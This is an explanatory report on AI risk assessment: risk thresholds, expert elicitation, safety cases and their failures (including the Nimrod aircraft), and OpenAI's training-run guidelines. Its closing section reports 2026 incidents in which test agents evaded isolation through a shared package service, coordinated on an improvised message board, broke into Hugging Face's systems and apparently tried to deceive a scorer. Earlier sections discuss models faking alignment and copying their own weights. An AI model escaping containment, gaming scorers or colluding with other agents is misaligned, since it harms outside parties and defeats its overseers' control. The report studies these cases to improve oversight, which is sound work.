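The system also needs a safe action to take when a check fails. The tank's gate can shut the valve, but an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database may do more damage by stopping than by continuing.

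## Risk models and expert estimates

When tests and proofs cannot rule out a catastrophe, a developer can still estimate its probability and compare that estimate with a limit. Nuclear regulators have used this approach for decades. The calculation is just as easy for AI, but many of its inputs are guesses, which can differ enough to change whether the estimated risk is within the limit.

### Limits on risk and limits on capability

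A risk threshold might require that the chance of an AI-assisted attack causing a week-long regional blackout stay below 1 in 1,000 a year. A capability threshold for the same danger would concern only what the model can do, for example whether it can break into an industrial control system without human help. Whether that ability leads to a blackout depends on how many attackers use the model, how well the safeguards work and how well the grid is defended.

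*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds because they limit the harm itself. The same limit in deaths or dollars can apply to both cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas two capability thresholds may unintentionally allow very different amounts of risk.

Developers can measure capabilities far more reliably than risks. There are few past accidents to learn from, and governments, rather than developers, hold most of the intelligence about attackers. A strict risk limit also gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate, which is easy when the inputs are uncertain. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest having separate assessors estimate separate steps of an attack.

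They would therefore use risk thresholds mainly to help decide where to set capability thresholds. The risk estimate would be one of several considerations in a release decision. Exceeding the risk threshold might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, without automatically blocking the release. A risk threshold used this way is not binding, but the capability threshold it helps set could be.

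### A small event tree

An event tree starts with an event that could lead to harm and branches wherever a safeguard may work or fail. The one below follows criminals who try to use a public AI model to black out a region. All the numbers are invented.

| Stage | Chance that the attack gets this far from the stage before | Attacks a year that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal group tries to use the model | – | 5 |
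| The model's refusals fail | 10% | 0.5 |
| The developer's monitoring misses the misuse | 20% | 0.1 |
| The attackers get into the grid's control system | 5% | 0.005 |
| Operators cannot restore power within a week | 10% | 0.0005 |

The estimate is 0.0005 blackouts a year, or a chance of about 1 in 2,000. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the estimate is half of it and the developer passes.

Suppose that experts know the chance of getting into the control system only to within a factor of ten, from 2% to 20%. The risk of a blackout then lies between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 500 a year, a range that includes the limit. The developer breaches the limit if the true chance of getting in is above 10%. On this evidence, the developer fails if it has to prove that the risk is low enough, but passes if a regulator has to prove that the risk is too high. If all four percentages were equally uncertain, the highest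 and lowest estimates of the risk would differ by a factor of 10,000.

The stages may also be linked. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that most current models treat such quantities as independent. But an AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. In the blackout example, criminals who can get past the refusals may be unusually good at hiding from the monitoring. If the monitoring misses 60% of them instead of 20%, the yearly risk triples to about 1 in 670 and breaches the limit. Modelling these links takes a lot of work, because five quantities make 10 pairs and ten quantities make 45.

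The tree also covers only one route to harm. Several workshop participants thought that many current methods in effect give a lower bound on total risk, because they model only some of the possible scenarios. A lower bound is good enough for comparing safeguards, but a developer trying to prove it is under a limit needs an upper bound. A limit for one route should also be stricter than a limit for all routes together. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, and replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together.

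Even so, a developer could use the tree to set a capability threshold. With the original figures, the risk reaches the limit when attackers have a 10% chance of getting into the control system. The developer would find the skill level at which a model gives attackers that chance, and require stronger safeguards for models at or above it. If refusals failed 5% of the time instead of 10%, the chance could rise to 20% before the risk reached the limit. All of this requires translating a model's test scores into an attacker's real-world chance of success.

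### Asking experts for the numbers

The most detailed attempt at risk modeling so far concerns cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. They first estimated these quantities without AI, using past incidents and expert review, and then estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty.

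Human experts estimated the quantities in one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies. Of the 43 experts approached, nine agreed to take part. For each quantity and each level of AI ability, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their reasons in an online workshop and then estimated again. This is a form of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. The process is slow because a full round for this one model would take 50 estimates from each person.

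The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 1. They disagreed more about those quantities when the AI was more capable. Only some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, and the correlation between distance and width ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the figure for a world without AI, and another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability.

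Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts to supply estimates for all nine models. On the ransomware model, its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its other quantities were up to 70% lower. The human and simulated experts' estimates of how much AI raises the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten, which is as wide as the uncertainty that reversed the conclusion in the blackout example. Jackson and colleagues also warn that this method may be circular, because the AI making the estimates is the same kind of system as the AI being assessed.

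The AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. It appeared to lower the damage from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies, but Murray and colleagues think this was partly an artefact of the simulated experts' narrow ranges. They recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions and published them so that other experts could see precisely where they disagree. The numbers are also out of date, because they assume an AI that solves an eighth of the tasks in one of the two benchmarks, and a model can now break into AISI's hardest range unaided.

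*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) adapts methods from nuclear safety but requires less precision. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors trace paths forward from a system's abilities and backward from possible harms, then place each risk in a broad band and record their assumptions. Broad bands avoid implying more accuracy than the evidence supports, but when a risk limit falls inside a band, the estimate can't show whether the risk is above or below it.

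*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk, conducted with 272 experts in late 2025. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe within five years was at least 10% if nobody added new safeguards. For AI with dangerous capabilities, the estimate was 21.5%, falling to 12% with pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

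These alarming figures use a broad definition of "catastrophic", which covered more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars, so the financial threshold is not very high. Some of the experts had volunteered, and people who specialise in a risk may worry about it more than others do. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one of them defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, so the gap is partly due to differences in what people were forecasting.

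The experts in the study disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, which is the estimate that a risk threshold for catastrophes depends on. The 95% interval around the 21.5% average, from 16.9% to 26.4%, does not show this disagreement, because it describes uncertainty about the group's average and not the spread of individual views.

Experts can check at least some forecasts about AI against events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey on whether AI would, by 2040, solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. A quarter of the experts gave an 81% chance and another quarter gave 30%. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in 2026. One result cannot show who forecasts well in general, but a long series of such questions could.

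Risk models of catastrophes get no such feedback. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but an AI risk model is meant to prevent the events that would test it. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking individual parts instead. For example, researchers could compare the experts' estimate for one step of an attack with the result of a human uplift trial on that step. They also suggest building several models on different assumptions. If they all rank the same safeguard as the most useful, a developer can act on that even if the models' estimates of total risk differ widely.

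### What nuclear power has to go on

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex engineered system. A fault tree works backward from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Some inputs were judgements, but many came from records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. A plant has hundreds of valves, so even a few years of operation provide a lot of evidence. Nobody has comparable records of criminals using AI to attack power grids.

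The Commission then set numerical goals in 1983, under which the risk of death from reactor accidents should not exceed 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans face. According to *Affirmative safety*, reactor designs must also show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. A hundred reactors that only just met this target would have about one core damage accident a century between them. American regulators use the safety goals to judge whether the industry as a whole needs new requirements, note Koessler and colleagues, who would similarly use risk thresholds to set capability thresholds for AI. In Britain, a member of the public's annual risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

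Core melts have been somewhat more frequent than the 1975 study predicted. It put the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so that rate would imply about one accident. There have been three, at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. If the predicted rate were right, the chance of three or more would be about 8%. The comparison is rough, because the study examined two American reactors and Chernobyl's design was very different. The United States has had one meltdown in more than 4,000 reactor-years, which is compatible with the prediction.

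Fukushima also shows the danger of treating failures as independent. Three cores melted there because one tsunami, higher than the plant's designers had allowed for, knocked out the power needed to cool all of them. If we count melted cores instead of accidents, the total is five, against a prediction of one. These mistakes came from an industry with good component data and designs that change slowly, whereas AI developers release new models every few months.

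### Who should choose the acceptable level

Even with better estimates, someone has to decide how much risk to accept. That includes deciding how to weigh lives against scientific progress, and how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but think regulators have the most legitimacy to set them.

Regulators in other industries have set limits on risk by looking at the risks people accept in daily life, comparing costs with benefits, or, most often, copying an existing limit. The resulting limits vary enormously. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable chance is 1 in a million a year under British limits on transporting dangerous substances, but 1 in 100 billion under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. Maritime regulators based their balance of risk and benefit on aviation, using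 airlines' revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would understate the benefits of AI, because much of the value of a scientific discovery made with it would never appear in the developer's accounts.

*Affirmative safety* would have developers prove that they meet set limits on risk. Its illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. The table of limits gives no time period. If the loss-of-control limit applied to each release and the industry released 50 models a year, the combined risk could reach 1 in 2,000 a year.

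A regulator would also have to define what counts as a developer's own risk. Koessler and colleagues generally favour counting only the risk a new model adds. But if each company compares its model with equally dangerous ones it expects from rivals, every company can report adding almost no risk while the total risk keeps rising.

Developers would then need strong enough evidence to show that they meet the limit. *Affirmative safety* suggests, for example, giving a developer a set of models that behave identically, some of which have been trained to disobey when they think nobody is watching. The developer would have to identify those models using its own tools. Passing would be useful evidence, but it would not produce a probability to compare with 1 in 100,000.

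Some workshop participants thought developers should build the basic risk models and outside evaluators should challenge them with independent information. They warned against letting an organisation audit a developer to which it has sold services. Under this arrangement, the people who estimate the risk need not decide how much is acceptable. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain has yet to define either acceptable harms or risk thresholds. In the meantime, companies implicitly decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they develop or release a model, as Koessler and colleagues point out.

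## Safety cases, which combine the evidence in one argument

Tests, proofs and risk estimates each support only part of the claim that a system is safe. In many hazardous industries, the developer combines them in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted them after a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, most had relied on design rules, and critics said that following the rules did not make companies think hard enough about what could go wrong.

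### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety cases for frontier AI* lists four components of a safety case. The objectives define what "safe enough" means, the arguments explain why the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. Readers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

A safety case has to explain why its evidence is enough to support its main claim, and that claim has to be about the outcome. Good test results without that explanation are therefore not a safety case, and neither is a list of procedures that the developer followed.

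Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, want every step to be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the claim above them must be true. They also want developers to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step. The developer records each defeater in the case and then either refutes it or openly accepts it as a remaining risk.

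### A short case for one hazard

Suppose a developer is training a model that might try to copy itself to an outside server. The hazard is that a working copy of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, leaves the developer's computing cluster. The developer wants to claim that this will not happen during a 60-day training run. The figures in this example are invented.

The weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. A gateway lets at most 5 gigabytes a day out of the cluster, so no more than 300 gigabytes can leave in 60 days. The main claim follows if three smaller claims are true.

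| Claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| A working copy takes up more than 300 gigabytes | The best compression the developer tried produced a working copy of 500 gigabytes | The model may find a better method |
| All data leaving the cluster goes through the gateway | Outside specialists spent two weeks looking for another route and found none | The model may be more skilled than the specialists |
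| The gateway never lets out more than 5 gigabytes a day | A machine-checked proof about the gateway's program | The proof assumes that the clock is right, and anyone who moves the date forward gets a fresh allowance |

The scope of a safety case matters as much as its claims. If the developer extends the run to 120 days, 600 gigabytes can leave, enough for the compressed copy. Two 60-day runs of the same model, each with its own gateway, would have the same effect, even though each run looks safe on its own.

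The developer can easily address some of the defeaters. It can cut the allowance to 1 gigabyte a day, so that a working copy would have to fit into 60 gigabytes, and it can take the time from a clock that nothing inside the cluster can change.

The defeater about the specialists is harder to answer. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measured from the more useful claim the developer wants to infer from it. Here the specialists found no other route, but the developer needs to claim that none exists. Suppose the developer initially gave even odds that another route existed. If the specialists would miss a real route 40% of the time, their failure to find one raises the probability that there is none from 50% to only 71%. If they would miss a real route just 5% of the time, it rises to 95%. The developer could estimate the miss rate by planting routes and counting how many the specialists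 find.

A cautious reviewer would then add up the doubts. If the reviewer has 5% doubt about other routes, 3% about compression and 1% about the gateway, the chance that at least one claim is false is at most 9%. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe. A false claim would not by itself lead to an escape, since the model may never try to leave, but the developer would need separate evidence that it won't try.

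### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments a developer could make into four categories: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference.

In an inability argument, such as the cyber template described earlier, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. In a control argument, such as the case about the weights, the developer claims that the restrictions around the model would prevent it from causing a catastrophe even if it tried.

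In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe but claims that it won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. Good behaviour in a wide range of tests supports this claim, but the developer also has to argue that the behaviour will continue in use. Users may collectively search harder for jailbreaks than the testers did, and testing may have missed rare inputs that trigger disastrous behaviour.

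Clymer and colleagues describe two ways to deal with this. The developer could argue that the model would be dangerous only if it were faking good behaviour while it waited for an opportunity, and then show that it isn't faking. It could also look inside the model for signs of whether it "knows" that its actions are harmful. They expect both approaches to require fundamental research advances. The first has become harder with models that readily recognise tests.

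A deference argument relies on AI advisers to judge whether other AI systems are safe. The developer has to show that the advisers judge at least as reliably as human decision-makers, which requires a trustworthiness argument about the advisers. Any weakness in that argument also weakens the safety case for every system they approve.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the categories in this order as models become more capable. They graded sixteen example arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how much confidence they could provide, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems. None received the top grade on all three. In cybersecurity, most inability arguments no longer hold for the strongest models, so developers now depend on arguments that need more research.

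### How companies and regulators can use a case

A safety case usually informs a decision. The developer writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator decides whether to go ahead. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that companies could use one for decisions about training and release, and keep it up to date afterwards. If a safeguard stops working, staff can trace which claims depended on it.

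A safety case requires a developer to justify its own safety framework, not just follow it. For instance, the developer has to explain why a model below a capability threshold is safe enough to release. The illustrative case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* sets the objective of keeping the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million a year. With risk estimates as uncertain as those in the previous section, nobody could show that a frontier model meets this objective.

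In the same sketch, the developer argues that the model would still be safe after a year of improvements to the software around it, and after extra training that uses 10% as much computing power as the original training. Once either limit is reached, the developer has to write a new case.

Governments could require safety cases only to learn what developers are doing, without any power to stop them. A regulator could also refuse a licence until it accepts the case, as regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways do. Or the case could be examined after an accident to judge whether the developer was negligent.

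The alternative is for the regulator to write specific rules. Rules are public, and inspectors can check compliance quickly and consistently. But rules go out of date, and the regulator has to know which precautions work. With safety cases, the developer has to work that out, and it usually knows more than the regulator. Developers can also adopt new methods without a change in the law. The drawback is that acceptance depends on a reviewer's judgement, so a poor case may be accepted and a regulator may come to rely on the industry it supervises. *Safety cases for frontier AI* finds that conditions in frontier AI mostly favour safety cases, because the technology changes fast and only a few well-funded companies develop it.

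A safety case best meets the burden-of-proof condition, out of the four conditions for a binding requirement, and is weakest on fixing the test in advance. Clymer and colleagues propose that regulators publish guidelines on how they assess safety cases, and turn these into hard standards wherever possible. Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are rigid, whereas a safety case is supposed to change with the system. European lift law combines published standards with flexibility by keeping the standards voluntary.

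### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. It wants a documented safety argument before it starts or continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, so a model could fail review long before anyone considers releasing it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and expects the guidelines to change.

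卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes what the document has to cover:

- **Alignment training.** Staff and automated tools review the training data, and AI agents look for flawed tasks in which a model could earn a high score by cheating. The company also tracks whether the model recognises tests and adapts to them.
- **Containment.** OpenAI secures the sandboxes and the infrastructure beneath them in several layers, attacks them continually to find weaknesses, and keeps records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter.
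- **Monitoring.** The monitors should catch nearly all misbehaviour of known kinds, and every priority alert has a deadline for a response.

When the document is finished, another staff member looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond. The wording leaves it unclear whether the dissenter comes from the training team or a different one. Someone on the training team would share its deadlines and might be reluctant to delay the run.

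Senior leaders, including the head or vice president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the leaders in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case and for any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors should get enough access to check it. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, may invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

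If nobody acknowledges a priority alert by its deadline, the affected run pauses automatically. This guards against a warning that arrives at night and goes unread. But acknowledging an alert is much easier than resolving it. In September's chatbot incident, a person began checking within three minutes of the alert, yet the work continued for more than two hours. A pause triggered only by a missed acknowledgment would probably have made no difference.

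An earlier rule was stricter on this point. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, gives staff who receive a highest-priority alert 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on continuing, but it relies on people to stop the work. A better rule would pause the activity automatically after 30 minutes unless someone has shown that the alert is false. OpenAI's November rules already require an automatic stop when a model reaches the internet.

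The guidelines require more than just writing a document. Still, everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model, and the research head responsible for a run may also be one of its reviewers. Neither 卜 nor IT之家 reports any standard for how convincing a safety case has to be.

The value of a dissenting report also depends on how free its author is to dissent. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their dismissal by OpenAI has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and the three deny that they broke the company's rules. But staff who are afraid to speak openly are unlikely to write a blunt report about a run that senior leaders want.

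### The Nimrod safety case

One of the worst failures of a safety case concerned the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft built in the 1960s. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto hot pipes, and all 14 people on board died. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the official account, in which nearby enemy forces cut short the search of the crash site, although people there took photographs and recovered recording equipment. Haddon-Cave (2017), the lawyer who led the inquiry, called the accident "a pure tech failure" and the largest loss of British service personnel in a single incident in a theatre of war since the Falklands in 1982.

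The aircraft had a safety case, under a military scheme introduced in 2002. BAE Systems, a defence company, drew it up with a Ministry of Defence project team, and another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* notes that the government asked the inquiry to assess who was responsible for this safety case and how safety cases were compiled in general.

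*The Nimrod Review* (2009), which made 90 recommendations, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*). The case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. The review concluded that a careful case would have caught the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

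News Sniffer's *RAF Nimrod air crash investigation delivers devastating verdict*, an archived press report, adds that BAE Systems rushed the work and cut corners. In 2004 the company gave ministry officials and QinetiQ a misleading impression of how it had assessed the hot-air pipes, which later set the leaking fuel alight. Neither QinetiQ, the outside adviser, nor the ministry, a customer with every reason to care, stopped the safety case. OpenAI's reviewers could be misled in the same way if they see only what the training team writes, so the auditors' access matters more than the number of signatures.

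As Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* describes, the review's proposed remedy was for engineers to write short, readable "risk cases" in-house, concentrating on what could go wrong. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them.

Clymer and colleagues have revived the idea for AI in a different form. They propose that outside experts write a risk case against the developer's safety case, and that the evaluator hear both, as in a trial. Regulators would fund the experts, so that at least as much skilled effort goes into attacking the system as into defending it. Feakins and colleagues object that this misreads the original proposal, under which risk cases would have replaced safety cases. They are right, but the ministry's rejection of risk cases as a replacement does not settle whether they would help alongside safety cases. BAE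 Systems would have found it harder to gloss over the pipes if someone else had been paid to look for fire risks.

### Whether safety cases reduce harm

There is almost no systematic evidence on whether safety cases work. *Safety cases for frontier AI* cites a 2021 review that found little empirical evidence that they do, but also reports that most practitioners consider them effective and that Britain recognises them as best practice. Practitioners know the method well, but many of them write or review safety cases for a living, and a case that missed a danger appears to have worked until an accident happens.

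Better evidence would be hard to get, because serious accidents are rare. An industry might have four major accidents in the decade before it adopts safety cases and two in the decade after. Even if the underlying average were still four a decade, two or fewer would occur by chance about 24% of the time. Industries also tend to adopt safety cases after a disaster, along with new equipment, new managers and stricter inspection, so any of these could have caused a real improvement.

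The Nimrod crash shows that a bad safety case can pass review. It doesn't show that safety cases do more harm than good, because nobody can count the crashes that good ones have prevented. A regulator that relies on safety cases for AI would be adopting a respected practice whose benefit nobody has measured.

### What AI developers have left out

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice. In their view, most of the AI literature uses a safety case to defend a finished model at release. In other industries, the case begins with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the evidence.

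Feakins and colleagues also find the analysis of hazards inconsistent. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes, such as those that kill thousands of people or do billions of dollars in damage. But a model that pursues a badly specified goal might do minor damage in one setting and enormous damage in another. Feakins and colleagues ask whether the bad goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches a billion dollars, and who would decide. An engineer would normally list the hazard first and then estimate its severity.

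One example safety case covers the hazard of a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims and that of a model that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, the developer has to show what it did during development, at release and afterwards. For weapons, the developer could start by removing dangerous material from the training data, then add refusal training and further safeguards, and finally have a named person accept the remaining risk.

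OpenAI's guidelines partly address the criticism, since they apply during training and call for a pause when new information undermines the case. But they start with reinforcement learning, after the developer has chosen the model's design and initial training data. Feakins and colleagues concede that AI has few established standards from which to derive detailed requirements, and that many numerical methods from other industries may not transfer. Safety engineers usually assess a system's intended use in a defined environment. Long (2026) argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that doing this for a highly capable AI raises unsolved scientific problems.

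Bloomfield and Rushby worry more about attitude, and regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance. They find that people in AI use safety cases less sceptically than they should. They suggest searching for defeaters throughout the work and writing counter-cases, which argue for the opposite conclusion. OpenAI's dissenting report comes close to a counter-case, but the dissenter starts after the argument is finished, when the team has a reason to defend it.

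Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that better habits would be enough. He thinks asking researchers to argue that a model is safe distorts their thinking, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case largely means collecting evidence about risks from the start, and that his complaint applies to "paper safety", where people write the case to confirm a decision already made. Their reply works for a well-run case, but it doesn't cover how to get one from a company that has a launch date.

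Bloomfield and Rushby argue that reviewers should accept a case only when they cannot think of any new information that would change their minds. Nobody understands the inner workings of a frontier model in detail, so a reviewer could nearly always think of some. Applied strictly, this standard would stop most frontier development, but a looser one would bring back the judgement calls that a company can influence.

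### Whether a failed case stops development in time

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to using safety cases as the main way to slow AI development. Under the scheme he describes, a developer must convince outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy or else halt development.

He first objects that the halt comes too late. He compares it to planning to brake near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may work less well than expected. Some dangers also arise before release. For example, thieves could steal the method for building a model that its developer considers too dangerous to use. Rivals would also find it hard to believe a promise to stop later. Slowing down now shows that a company is serious and leaves time for an international agreement.

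He also expects auditors to approve dangerous models. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so auditors will have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies would then carry on as before, with the auditors' approval.

Instead, Westover wants immediate limits that don't depend on judging each model. One option would bar developers from using a model for AI research until it is six months old. Another would cap the computing power they use for such research at zero or 10% of the level at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, researchers would develop a proper science of risk assessment, and governments would try to agree on an international ban that lasts until someone knows how to build powerful AI safely.

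Defenders of safety cases can answer part of the complaint about timing. A developer can include theft among the hazards, and OpenAI's version applies before training continues. *Safety cases for frontier AI* also includes allowances for future improvement, which provide a safety margin. But the margin has to match the pace of improvement. Between one generation of OpenAI's models and the next, AISI's hardest cyber range went from unsolved to solved on every completed run, so a margin of less than a full generation would have been too small.

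If no compelling safety case exists, auditors might either approve dangerous models or refuse them. Auditors who hold the developer to its burden of proof should refuse them all, and Westover lists pausing for too long among his lesser worries. His prediction about approval depends on how people behave under pressure. The Nimrod safety case supports that prediction, because it was approved with far less money at stake.

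His alternatives are easier to enforce, since an inspector can check a model's age or a company's computing budget without deciding whether the model is safe. But because they don't distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, they would hold back harmless research along with dangerous research. They also don't specify when to relax the limits. A government that adopted a cap could require an accepted safety case before raising it, so that development would already be slow while the auditors decided.

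## What incidents have revealed

Tests, proofs and safety cases are meant to show in advance that a system will not cause harm, but an incident can show that one of their claims was false. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against real people or external computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The incidents led to new requirements, and OpenAI could have written some of them two months earlier.

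### What a single failure proves

A single failure refutes a claim that something cannot happen. If a developer claims that agents in its test environment cannot reach the internet, one agent that reaches it proves the claim wrong. But that failure does not show how often agents get out. Estimating that requires counting the exposure, meaning all the runs in which an agent could have got out.

Anthropic has published one of the few such counts. After OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic searched its records and found three cases in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' systems. The law firm Lowenstein reports in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that six of the 141,006 runs that could have reached the internet were affected, or about 1 in 23,500. If the six were independent, the 95% confidence interval would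 run from about 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000, but they came from only three incidents, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The count also depended on which transcripts Anthropic searched. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that the first review missed a batch of transcripts and that a wider search found a fourth incident, from January. The wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, according to Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026). Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is weak evidence of safety unless the models in all those transcripts could have reached the internet.

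Near misses, in which something stops a failure before it does harm, show how much safety depended on the last barrier. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests and no agent harms anyone outside, but in 50 of them an agent gets through the inner barrier and only the outer one stops it. The outer barrier has been tested only 50 times, so by the 3/*n* rule its failure rate could still be as high as 6%. If the next model gets through the inner barrier ten times as often, there could be as many as 30 escapes in the next 100,000 tests. A company that recorded only actual harm would have no reason to expect them.

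### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that test whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone and offline. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examined what the agents did in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

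Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. ExploitGym estimates that this is true of 30–40% of its target programs. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers. They believed an automatic scorer would also check how they had got them, but OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

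OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could deceive it. A requirement to keep answers off the internet would remove the reason for the attack in OpenAI's account, but agents trying to deceive a scorer would still have a reason to break in.

The failure rate also depends heavily on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI launched. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Testing agents one at a time would have missed this, because contact with other agents changed what they did.

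OpenAI had assumed that an agent with no direct connection to the internet or to other agents was isolated. But the agents could all reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages, and they used it to contact each other and to get online.

There were warnings before the break-in. In May, agents in training left each other notes on the same service, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed around that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents' activity knocked the service out. OpenAI repaired it, restricted it and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the break-in began.

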